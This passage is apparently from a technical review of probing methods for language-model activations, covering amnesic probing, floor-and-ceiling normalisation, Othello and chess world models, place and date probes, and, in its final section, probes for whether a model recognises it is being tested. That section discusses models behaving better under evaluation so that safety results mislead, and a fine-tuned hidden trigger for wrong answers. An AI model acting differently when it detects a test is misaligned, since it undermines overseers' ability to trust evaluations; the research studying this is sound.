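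Their alternative, conditional probing, gives the baseline to both probes:

gain = score(baseline and activation together) − score(baseline alone)

Conditional probing measures what an activation adds to the word vectors, without lowering its score for leaving out information they already provide. In ELMo, plain subtraction of the word vectors' score put the second layer 0.04 bits behind the first on part of speech (0.16 against 0.20). Conditional probing halved the difference (0.20 against 0.22). In RoBERTa, a transformer that fills in missing words, plain subtraction suggested that the later layers lose information about part of speech. According to Hewitt and colleagues, those layers lose only what the word vectors already provided.

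For a user's age, the baseline could be a count of the words in the conversation. A gain of 0.05 over that baseline would show that the activations add information about age, but that information could be all the evidence in the conversation or a tenth of it. A gain also does not show that training produced the extra information, because the untrained networks in the experiments on hidden Markov models scored about as well as the trained ones.

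### When the model does not use what the probe decodes

The direct way to find out whether a model uses a property is to remove it and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a transformer similar to RoBERTa. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until none did better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT predicted words from the altered activations of its last layer. Without any deletion, it was right about 94% of the time.

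| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe can read where phrases start from BERT's last layer, but removing that information did not harm the model's predictions. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no clear relation to the damage that removal caused. The comparison with random directions matters most in the last row, because removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the 768 available directions. After a deletion that large, the model could predict almost nothing, whichever directions were removed.

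Removing the property might also delete something that merely correlates with it. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output step. This restored accuracy for most properties, but not for grammatical relations.

Whether BERT uses a property also depends on the task. For the results in the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing the directions for phrase starts lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points more than removing random directions, and removing those for phrase ends lowered it by about 1.1 points more. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which the test on the last layer would not detect.

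As a shortcut, many researchers delete only the direction that the probe found. Jiang (2026) explains in *Refit the Probe* why the result is uninformative. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no fact y twice, as the activation (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number breaks the probe, but a new probe can read y from the second. The network's performance collapses if the rest of the network reads the first number and stays the same if it reads the second, even though y remains in the activation in both cases.

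Jiang found this in small networks trained to keep track of a running state, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In one network, a probe's accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion, and a new probe reached 0.988 afterwards. On this task and another that involves combining permutations, single deletions lowered performance by at most 4.9%. Repeated deletion, as in *Amnesic Probing*, removed between 78% and 98% of the above-chance performance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9%.

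In most of the ten cases, the researchers deleted the directions from the network's last layer, and the erased fact was the answer the network had learned to output, which makes these large drops less surprising. A user's age is a harder case because a chatbot rarely has to state it. The method also removes only what linear probes can detect. In one of Jiang's networks, a new probe scored 0.514 after the deletions, where chance is 0.5, but the network still solved the task, so a model can apparently use information that no linear probe can detect.

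The layer where a probe scores best is not necessarily the layer where deleting a direction does the most damage. In a 12-layer Pythia model that Jiang fine-tuned to track the depth of nested brackets, a probe was most accurate at the last layer (98.8%). Deleting a single direction hurt performance most four layers earlier, where it caused an average drop of 30 points, though the drop varied widely between runs.

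### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Even with all these controls, a score of 0.6 may be excellent or poor. Garg proposes comparing it with two reference points. Let T be the target, I the full input and O a restricted part of the input that the researcher chooses, which needs none of the inference in question. Then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)
ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variance that T still has once O is known, and E is the average over the data. The floor is therefore the best R² that any predictor could get from O, and the ceiling is the best it could get from I. The difference is the headroom. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

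U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the keyboard example, suppose that the target is who typed the second message, O is that message alone, and I is both messages. The highest possible R² is 0.36 from the second message alone and 0.46 from both. Only a score between these two values can show that a model combined the messages, because a network that retained nothing from the first message could still reach 0.36. A probe can also score below the 0.36 floor, since the activations may have lost even the information in O.

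The same method can give similar results for probes with very different raw scores. Garg applied it to scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells. The probe's target combined the technical noise in a gene's measurements with real variation between cells. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. Technical noise alone gave a floor of 0.60 on the first dataset and 0.13 on the second, so the probe recovered 57% and 52% of the headroom, respectively.

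### How headroom disappears

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot has inferred the user's age, so she probes for how long the user will take to read a reply. That time depends on the reply's length, which is directly observable, and on the user's age, which the model must infer from the conversation.

If children and adults read at almost the same speed, length alone predicts reading time and the floor rises to the ceiling, which Garg calls weak target sensitivity. If children read much more slowly but the conversation contains no sign of age, the ceiling falls to the floor, which is weak identification. In either case, the probe can show nothing more because there is no gap between the floor and the ceiling.

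Garg proves a bound for each mechanism. Write Z for the hidden variable and X for the part of the input that is not in O. Then

headroom ≤ E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)
headroom ≤ M² I(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T))

L(O) is the most that the target can change per unit of change in Z, and M is the most that Z can change the target in total. I(X; Z | O) is the mutual information, in nats, between the extra evidence and the hidden variable once O is known. In the keyboard example, the second bound is close to the true headroom. A single message carries 0.28 bits, or 0.19 nats, about the typist. The target is 0 or 1, so M is 1. Its variance is 0.25, which gives a bound of 0.39. The true headroom with no restricted information is 0.36.

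Weak identification means that the link between the hidden variable and the input has failed. Weak target sensitivity can occur even when all three links between the variable and the probe hold, and the remedy is to probe for age directly. If the headroom is wide and U is low, then probably either the activations did not retain the information or the probe could not extract it, but we cannot tell which from U.

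In simulated gene data, Garg independently reduced how informative the measurements were about the hidden variable and how strongly the target depended on it. The headroom stayed large only when the measurements were informative and the target depended strongly on the hidden variable.

### A test where the reference points are exact

Garg's main experiment uses meta-analysis, which statistically combines several studies of the same effect. Each study's result differs from the overall effect partly because of sampling error, whose variance σ² the study reports, and partly because the studies themselves differ, for example in their patients. The variance of these real differences, τ², cannot be observed directly. Each study should be weighted by 1/(σ² + τ²), so anyone combining the results has to infer τ² from how widely the results vary.

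Garg trained small transformers to predict the overall effect from 32 simulated studies, giving them each study's result and the logarithm of its σ². Garg then probed for the logarithm of the sum of the correct weights. The restricted information was the list of reported variances, and the full input also included the results. Because the simulation's rules are known, Garg could compute the floor and ceiling by numerical integration.

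The networks then received data from a different distribution, and sampling error's median share of the variance rose from 0.31 to 0.71. The figures for the largest network are averages over five runs.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.012 | 0.092 |
| Ceiling | 0.822 | 0.466 |
| U | 0.78 | 0.82 |

For the original data,

U = (0.64 − 0.012) / (0.822 − 0.012) = 0.628 / 0.810 ≈ 0.78

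The raw scores fell without the representation deteriorating. The data contained less information, so the best possible score fell even more steeply, and the probe still recovered about four-fifths of it from the network's activations. The small rise in U is well within the variation between runs. The fall in the best possible score accounts for about four-fifths of the lost headroom, so weak identification was the main cause.

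With linear probes, the gain over the reported variances was 0.95 of the headroom for linear probes on both datasets. Conditional probing would have wrongly suggested a loss in the representation, because the gain itself fell from 0.58 on one dataset to 0.31 on the other.

Garg used the best of several linear and nonlinear probes for the scores in the table, so the probes might have done some of the inference themselves. They can't have done much of it, because linear probes alone scored 0.60 and 0.40.

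The network's squared error grew twelvefold. It had been 3% above the error of an ideal estimator that knows τ², and it rose to about twice that estimator's error. Part of this gap arises because the network is not given τ². But the network may also have made poor use of the information it had, which U does not measure.

### Estimating the ceiling and choosing the floor

Outside simulations, researchers have to estimate both reference points by training predictors on O and I. If the predictor for I misses relevant information, the estimated ceiling is too low and U is too high. In the meta-analysis, for example, when Garg used linear predictors throughout, the estimated ceiling on the original data fell from 0.82 to 0.63 and U rose from 0.78 to 0.95.

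For language models, the ceiling often cannot be estimated. Working out a city's coordinates from its name takes knowledge that a probe's training data does not contain, so no predictor trained on that data can show how high the ceiling is. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 in such cases, which can only lower a positive U, whereas a floor that is too low raises it. U is also unstable when the gap between floor and ceiling is small. With a floor of 0.95 and a ceiling of 1, a difference of 0.02 in the probe's score changes U by 0.4.

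The choice of O changes the question, so Garg recommends fixing it before looking at the probe scores, or reporting a series of increasingly rich baselines. In one such series, a probe predicts the energy of an electron orbital from a network fine-tuned on molecules. A baseline that included only the atoms and the charge gave a floor of 0.46, and adding shape, polarity and other properties raised it to 0.50. U fell only from 0.86 to 0.82, so the conclusion hardly depended on the baseline.

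Text is harder to handle, because the words of a conversation are the model's entire input. When Garg re-analysed published probes for board positions, places and users' attributes, O was a simple description of that input. For places and users, O contained nearly all the information in I, at least in principle. In those cases, the floor measured what a simple predictor could learn from the probe's training examples, so it depended on the predictor and the number of examples.

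U also measures a probe against the truth, so a probe with a U of 1 has matched the ideal estimate, which may differ from the model's own.

### Whether readability survives training

Carmichael found that a model doesn't always become easier to read with a probe as it gets better at prediction. The finding concerns one target, which the paper calls decision quality. The probe is meant to predict where the model's loss will be high, which happens when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next.

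Much of a model's loss can be predicted from its output, because a model tends to do badly where it is unsure. Carmichael therefore measured the size of the activation and the model's confidence, defined as the highest probability it gives to any token. The probes learned to detect tokens whose loss was higher than these two quantities would predict. The score is the rank correlation between the probe's output and the loss, controlling for confidence and activation size.

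These controls reduced the correlation in GPT-2 from 0.51 to 0.29. Across 14 models, they removed 60% of it on average, with a range of 44% to 76%. A further control, a small network trained to predict the loss from the final layer, left a correlation of 0.14 at GPT-2's best layer. Earlier activations therefore held some information that the network did not extract from the final layer.

Carmichael then compared the Pythia models, a family that its developers trained on the same text with nearly the same procedure.

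| Pythia model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Correlation after controlling for confidence | After also controlling for the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The 410M and 1.4B models, which have the same number of layers and heads, have the weakest signals of the eight sizes. A second 1.4B model, trained on text without duplicates, scored 0.10. More flexible probes helped only a little.

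The 1.4B model already scored 0.31 after 1,000 training steps. Both it and the 1B model dropped below 0.15 around step 16,000. The 1B model recovered, but the 1.4B model recovered only briefly and ended at 0.11. The 1.4B model's predictions still improved throughout training, and it finished with a better (lower) perplexity than the 1B model, 18.4 against 20.6.

The paper's title, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, claims more than this evidence supports. No other size in the Pythia family has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't separate the effect of layer count from that of head count. Nearly every size also has only one training run. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, but they score 0.31 and 0.09, so the training procedure must matter too.

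In Garg's terms, Carmichael controls for a floor but has no ceiling. An ideal predictor's output probabilities would contain everything the context reveals about the next token, so no activation could predict its errors better than those probabilities do. Some of the signal may therefore disappear simply because the model predicts better. That can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Pythia models still have the signal.

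Decision quality also differs in kind from targets such as the user's age or the position on a board. It describes how well one model does on one token, so two models reading the same conversation have different correct answers. A model could lose this signal and still have a readable estimate of the user's age, or the reverse. Carmichael leaves open whether signals for other targets, such as factual accuracy, disappear in the same models.

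## Probes for the state of a described or simulated world

In a board game, the moves so far determine the position. The ideal estimate of this hidden variable therefore equals its true value, and a probe could in principle score 1. This makes games a convenient test of whether a network that reads only a list of moves works out the position.

### Othello in two codings

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The list of moves therefore shows which squares have discs, but their colours have to be calculated.

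Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token named the square where a player moved, and the training data included neither the board nor the rules. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second network, trained without any of the games that open on one particular square (a quarter of all possible games), still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

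Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong on the trained network and 25.4% wrong on the untrained one, so it wasn't simply computing the flips itself. They concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

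Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the label for each disc, from black or white to "mine" (the player about to move) or "yours" (the opponent). The accuracy of linear probes rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% of a nonlinear probe for colour.

To see why the labels mattered so much, let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let s be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc's relative label is r = cs, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". If the activation contains r and s along two directions, the colour is

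c = rs

A piece's colour c (+1 for black, −1 for white) is the product of r (+1 if the piece belongs to the player to move, −1 if not) and s (+1 if Black is to move, −1 if White is). No weighted sum of r and s equals this product. Each player is to move about half the time, so "mine" means black in about half the positions and white in the rest, and the direction for r gives a linear probe almost no information about colour. A probe with a hidden layer can recover colour, because rs = |r + s| − 1 for these values and two hidden units are enough to compute the absolute value. A linear probe can also recover colour if it sees only positions with Black to move, since c then equals r.

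The relative coding suits the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "my" and "your" discs. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

They tested whether the network uses these directions by editing its internal representation of the board. They changed one of the opponent's discs into the mover's own by pushing the residual stream along the "mine" direction for that square at every layer, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 2.72 errors on average without the edit and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which adjusts the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output matches the new board, left 0.12 errors.

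However, the network's representation of the board doesn't account for all of its predictions. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. A growing share of the empty squares are legal moves by then, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board representation still worked in these positions, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several mechanisms for predicting legal moves.

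### How much of the Othello score requires flipping discs

A probe can get many squares right without using any information about flips, because many discs still have their original colour. Garg therefore set the baseline using a record of which player moved on each square and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The room for improvement over this baseline is the information that flips add.

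| Probe | Floor | Accuracy | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

The linear probe for colour did worse than the record of moves. Adding the activations to that record didn't improve a linear probe for colour, but it raised accuracy on the relative labels by 0.18. The placement of the discs is enough to explain an accuracy of 0.74, where chance is 0.46, so that accuracy doesn't show that the model represents colour in a partly linear way.

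That conclusion depends on the floor. If the restricted information is only the move number and the square's position, the floor drops to 0.62 and the same probe recovers a third of the headroom. The nonlinear probe's 45% is also too low, because Garg trained it on only about 4,700 positions per square. Li and colleagues' 98.3% accuracy would correspond to about 90% of the headroom.

The result for the relative labels holds with every floor Garg tried. Together with the edits, it makes Othello-GPT one of the clearest cases of a probe recovering an estimate that a network computes and uses. Other architectures seem to learn something similar. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and matched their internal features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy. The features were very similar across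 models.

### Chess, and the skill of the players

Games between people also contain evidence about the players. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained transformers to predict 16 million human games from the website Lichess, one character at a time. The larger model had 16 layers and 50 million parameters, and 99.8% of its moves were legal.

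Karvonen used the relative coding and trained separate linear probes for White's moves and Black's. The probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. To test them, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, without changing the list of moves. The share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. The edit also blurred the probe's readings of some other pieces.

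The list of moves doesn't include the players' skill levels, but a network that predicts human moves benefits from estimating them, since strong and weak players choose differently in the same position. A linear probe classified White's Elo rating, a measure of skill based on past results, as below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network.

This estimate of a person comes from behaviour alone, and it is harder to interpret than the board result. A few dozen moves don't determine a player's rating, so the best possible score is below 1, and nobody has calculated it. The task also leaves out players with middling ratings, who account for most of the games. When Karvonen tried to predict the exact rating, the average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the untrained network. Simple features, such as how many pieces White has lost, might explain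 part of the score, but no one has measured how well they predict ratings on their own.

Interventions give better evidence that the network uses an estimate of skill. Karvonen averaged the network's activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference as a "skill vector". Subtracting this vector cut the network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%, although more than 98% of the network's moves were still legal. Adding it raised the win rate only to 72.3%.

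The effect was larger when games began with 20 random moves. The network then won only 16.7% of the time, but adding the skill vector raised this to 43.2%. One explanation is that random moves resemble a weak player's, so the network predicts more weak moves. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. No weak player had made those moves, so the network's estimate was mistaken, but the probe's reading still matched the network's behaviour. This suggests that the probe tracks the network's estimate rather than the truth, although the probe might itself associate odd moves with low skill.

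### Places and dates

The location of a named place is a different kind of hidden variable, because the input contains only the name and the model has to supply the location from what it learned in training. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models the names of places, people, works and news events, then used ridge regression to predict coordinates or dates from the activation at the last token of each name.

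A probe can predict a place's location from the wording of its name, even if the language model doesn't represent geography. Some of the inputs were phrases such as "Iowa's Dallas County", and a probe trained on other places in Iowa can learn to associate the word "Iowa" with their location. Garg measured this effect by predicting the same targets from counts of short letter sequences in the names. Each pair of figures in the table gives the results for the models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

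| Target | Floor from spelling | Probe R² | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 46% / 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 75% / 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 21% / 54% |

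For the world and the United States, the activations contain much more information about location than the spelling does. They show no clear advantage for New York City, where the larger model's score is within the floor's margin of error and the smaller model's is below it. Names in the city often include a borough or a street number, so the larger model may score better because it uses these clues better. In Gurnee and Tegmark's own check, the probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of the training data, which supports this reading.

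The percentages are approximate because Garg had to set the ceiling to 1. They also don't show whether the model uses coordinates to answer geography questions.

Latitude, longitude and calendar year are also coordinates that people chose, like black and white in Othello. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curved functions of the date or location that a linear probe can read, instead of assuming the year itself is linear in the activations. It applies the method to Llama 2-7B's activations for nearly 30,000 songs, films and books and about 17,000 places in the United States.

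Garg applied the spelling test to Marks and Tegmark's probes for whether a statement is true. On statements that one number is larger than another, the wording alone predicts the answer with 99% accuracy, so a high probe score is little evidence that the probe detects truth. Transfer to other subjects is better evidence, because probes trained on statements about larger and smaller numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, where a predictor trained on wording was at chance.

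### Statements about a described world

A story or a set of instructions also describes a world whose state can change. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) was an early attempt to read that state. It used BART and T5, whose encoders read a text in both directions. The text listed the contents of several beakers, then gave instructions that changed them. To find a beaker's final contents, the probe averaged the activations over the words that introduced the beaker, then chose among all its possible states. Those words describe only the starting contents, so the network had to add any information about later changes to their activations.

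Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, recover complete statements from a left-to-right language model. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", their method first uses probes on individual tokens to find names and occupations. It then matches each name to an occupation by comparing the tokens' activations within a "binding subspace", a set of directions in which "Greg" resembles "nurse" but not "physicist". They trained the probes on simple template sentences, and the probes also worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish.

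They then tested three situations in which the model's answers contradict the text: the input instructed the model to answer wrongly, fine-tuning had given it a hidden trigger for wrong answers, or it relied on gender stereotypes about occupations. In all three, the statements decoded from the activations remained faithful to the text.

A monitor could use such a probe to notice when a model's answer conflicts with what it has read. But the text states these facts outright, so the experiments don't test whether a probe can recover something the model had to infer. A left-to-right model also computes the activations for "Greg is a nurse" before it reads any later text. If the misleading instruction follows the sentence, it can't change those activations, so a probe that reads them will be faithful to the text whatever the model later concludes. Testing the model's final estimate requires probing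 activations computed after the misleading instruction.

Activations at the end of the text may not contain the whole state, though. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that when Llama-3.1-70B reads texts in which objects move between seven boxes, it does not encode the contents of all the boxes in the residual stream of the final token. The model may still be able to retrieve the contents of one box from earlier tokens when a question requires it.

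The same paper warns that accuracy can be misleading in this task. If a text mentions 21 objects and a box holds three of them, a probe that always predicts "not present" is right 86% of the time.

### Good predictions from an inconsistent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a network's predictions are consistent with a single underlying world. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for journeys in Manhattan, some on shortest routes and others on random walks. Nearly all of the turns the networks predicted were possible, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path between new pairs of points 97% of the time.

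Two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, can be continued in the same ways. The compression test samples 30 continuations that the network accepts after one route and checks whether it also accepts them after the other. The network accepts a continuation if it gives each turn a probability above 1%. The distinction test uses two different states and checks whether the network accepts the continuations that are valid in only one of them. Vafa and colleagues also forced the networks to take detours and counted how many resulting routes were valid.

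They ran the same tests on Othello-GPT and on a second network that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games. The table's probe scores come from linear probes of the current intersection for the taxi networks, and from Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes of each square for the Othello networks.

| Network | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid with 10% random detours |
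|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Othello-GPT, the network in which Nanda and colleagues found linear directions, passes every test, so its behaviour is consistent with the probe results. The championship network shows how probe accuracy can make a model look better than it is. An accuracy of 91% per square leaves about six of the 64 squares wrong, and a few wrong squares can change which moves are legal.

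The taxi network trained on random walks is harder to judge. Its probe score is almost perfect, but it fails the compression test for half the states. The test is strict, because one mismatch in 30 samples counts as a failure. If every continuation were equally likely to cause a mismatch, a mismatch rate of only 2.3% would produce a score of 50%. The same network scores 100% when the test uses continuations of only one turn.

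These compression failures are prediction errors that barely affect ordinary scores. They aren't a consequence of predictive equivalence, which groups together histories with the same possible futures. Two routes to the same state have the same futures, so an ideal predictor would treat them alike. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network recovers the whole set of valid sequences if its next-token predictions are always valid, but being nearly always right guarantees much less. Their example is a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into columns until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

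### Boards that share the same legal moves

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues studied how a trained network learns something new. They gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled games and recorded the labels it then gave to other games. After repeating this with 100 sets of labels, they could see which boards the network tended to treat alike.

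A transformer trained on Othello moves tended to treat different boards as the same when they had the same legal next moves. Its score for telling boards apart, where 1 is perfect, was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. All five types of network tested scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. Networks fine-tuned to output the board itself often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

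This merging is close to what theory predicts for a transformer's last layer, which only has to predict the next move. Earlier layers can still distinguish boards that allow different moves later. Consistent with this, the error of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe rose from 1.7% after the seventh layer of Othello-GPT to 4.6% after the eighth and last. Fine-tuning on 100 examples probably relies mostly on the information that is easiest to use near the output, while a probe can use the layer that represents the board most clearly.

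The information also remains available for other tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to report which colour had more discs, it was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for a network without the earlier training on moves. The merging test covered only openings of up to ten moves, so its results may not hold for the rest of the game.

### Orbits without Newton's law

The same paper trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. The transformer predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. Planets move little between observations, so repeating the last position would score above 0.99, but the transformer's error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from that method.

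Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search instead produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. The same search recovered the correct law from a simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities.

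One objection is that the orbits give almost no evidence about a planet's own mass. A light planet and a heavier one follow nearly the same path around a much larger sun, so a model could predict positions almost perfectly without estimating the planet's mass, even though the force depends on it. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move and the masses can be inferred from their paths. The resulting formula was still wrong.

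Missing evidence therefore explains at most part of the failure, but the network may still represent the state of the orbit. It could represent each orbit by the size and shape of its ellipse and the planet's place along it, and predict every position correctly. The force would then be a complicated function of the network's variables, and hard to learn from a few examples. As with the black and white labels in Othello, the network may use different coordinates from the ones the researchers chose. Researchers could test this by probing for velocity and the parameters of the ellipse, then making edits along the directions the probes find.

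## Probes for whether the model takes its situation to be a test

A language model usually cannot see who sent a request. A question about toxic chemicals may come from a student, or from a company checking what the model will reveal before releasing it. A model that estimates which is true may answer the two senders differently. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from ordinary use "evaluation awareness". If a model behaves better when it takes a request to be a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

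The moves of an Othello game determine the board, but a prompt contains only indirect evidence of who sent it, such as a tidy list of four options, invented names or an implausible story.

### What the right answer would be

A probe for evaluation awareness should recover the model's own estimate that it is facing a test. Most studies label prompts by their source dataset, which shows at best whether a prompt really came from a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that dataset labels can be wrong even about that. WildChat, a collection of real conversations often used to represent ordinary use, includes people testing the model with jailbreaks. And a benchmark question is labeled "evaluation" even if the model treats it as an ordinary request.

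Asking a model whether it was being tested can't establish whether it had already inferred this, because the question changes the input and brings up testing. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Neither rate measures what the model had inferred while it was answering.

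### A direction built from yes-or-no answers

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked inside Llama-3.3-70B for an estimate of whether it is being tested. They ran about 200 questions, such as whether the model was aware of undergoing an evaluation, once with an answer that meant "test" and once with the opposite answer. They used the average difference between the activations at the answer token as the probe's direction. The question and its format are the same in both runs, so format cannot produce the difference. To score a new prompt, they projected the activation at every token onto this direction and averaged the results.

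They tested the direction on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half of them tests and half real requests. At layer 23 of 80, the direction separated tests from real requests with an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length, the number of special characters, and a random direction at the same layer had AUROCs of 0.584, 0.598, and 0.517.

These baselines are weak. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* reports that a classifier using only word counts reaches 0.993 on the same prompts, because the tests are artificial multiple-choice questions with words like "choice", while real users use words like "write" and "me". In Garg's terms, the dataset leaves almost no headroom above that score. The two scores aren't directly comparable, since the word classifier was trained on labelled SAD prompts and the probe was not, but any direction that responds to multiple-choice wording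 would score well here. The random direction was also tested at only one layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues picked the best of 80 layers on the same dataset they reported results for.

They then applied the direction to tests of deception. It classed as tests 100% of the prompts about insider trading, 94% of those about deliberate underperformance and 81% of the role-playing prompts, but only 37% of some short, realistic scenarios. They take this as a warning that models may recognise many safety tests. But the direction also flagged ordinary users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems, so it may be responding to the style of the text.

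### Model size and the wording of the contrast

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the distance between 0.5 and the AUROC at each model's best layer grows with model size according to a power law. They left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because those models' scores didn't follow the trend, and suggested that test data had leaked into Qwen's training.

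The trend looks less regular with more sizes from each family. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found that the AUROC in Qwen 2.5 rose to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. The highest score, 0.873, came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

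Prompt wording can determine whether a probe's score rises or falls with model size. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* put identical tasks inside six phrasings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, which gives 36 contrasts. On four Qwen models, the correlation between score and model size was positive for 21 contrasts and negative for 15. Changing only the ordinary-use phrasing moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Two directions from the same phrasings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different phrasings had an average cosine of 0.37.

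Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores, so a study with a single phrasing gives little evidence about which model is more aware of being tested. Chaudhary and colleagues' trend still held after a correction for the advantage larger models get from having more layers to choose from, with the correlation falling only from 0.60 to 0.56. Some individual scores hold up less well. Manek's result for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model is 0.190 from chance, which is closer to chance than the average for directions built from shuffled labels (0.220 or 0.203, depending on how the prompts were laid out).

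### Format crossed with context

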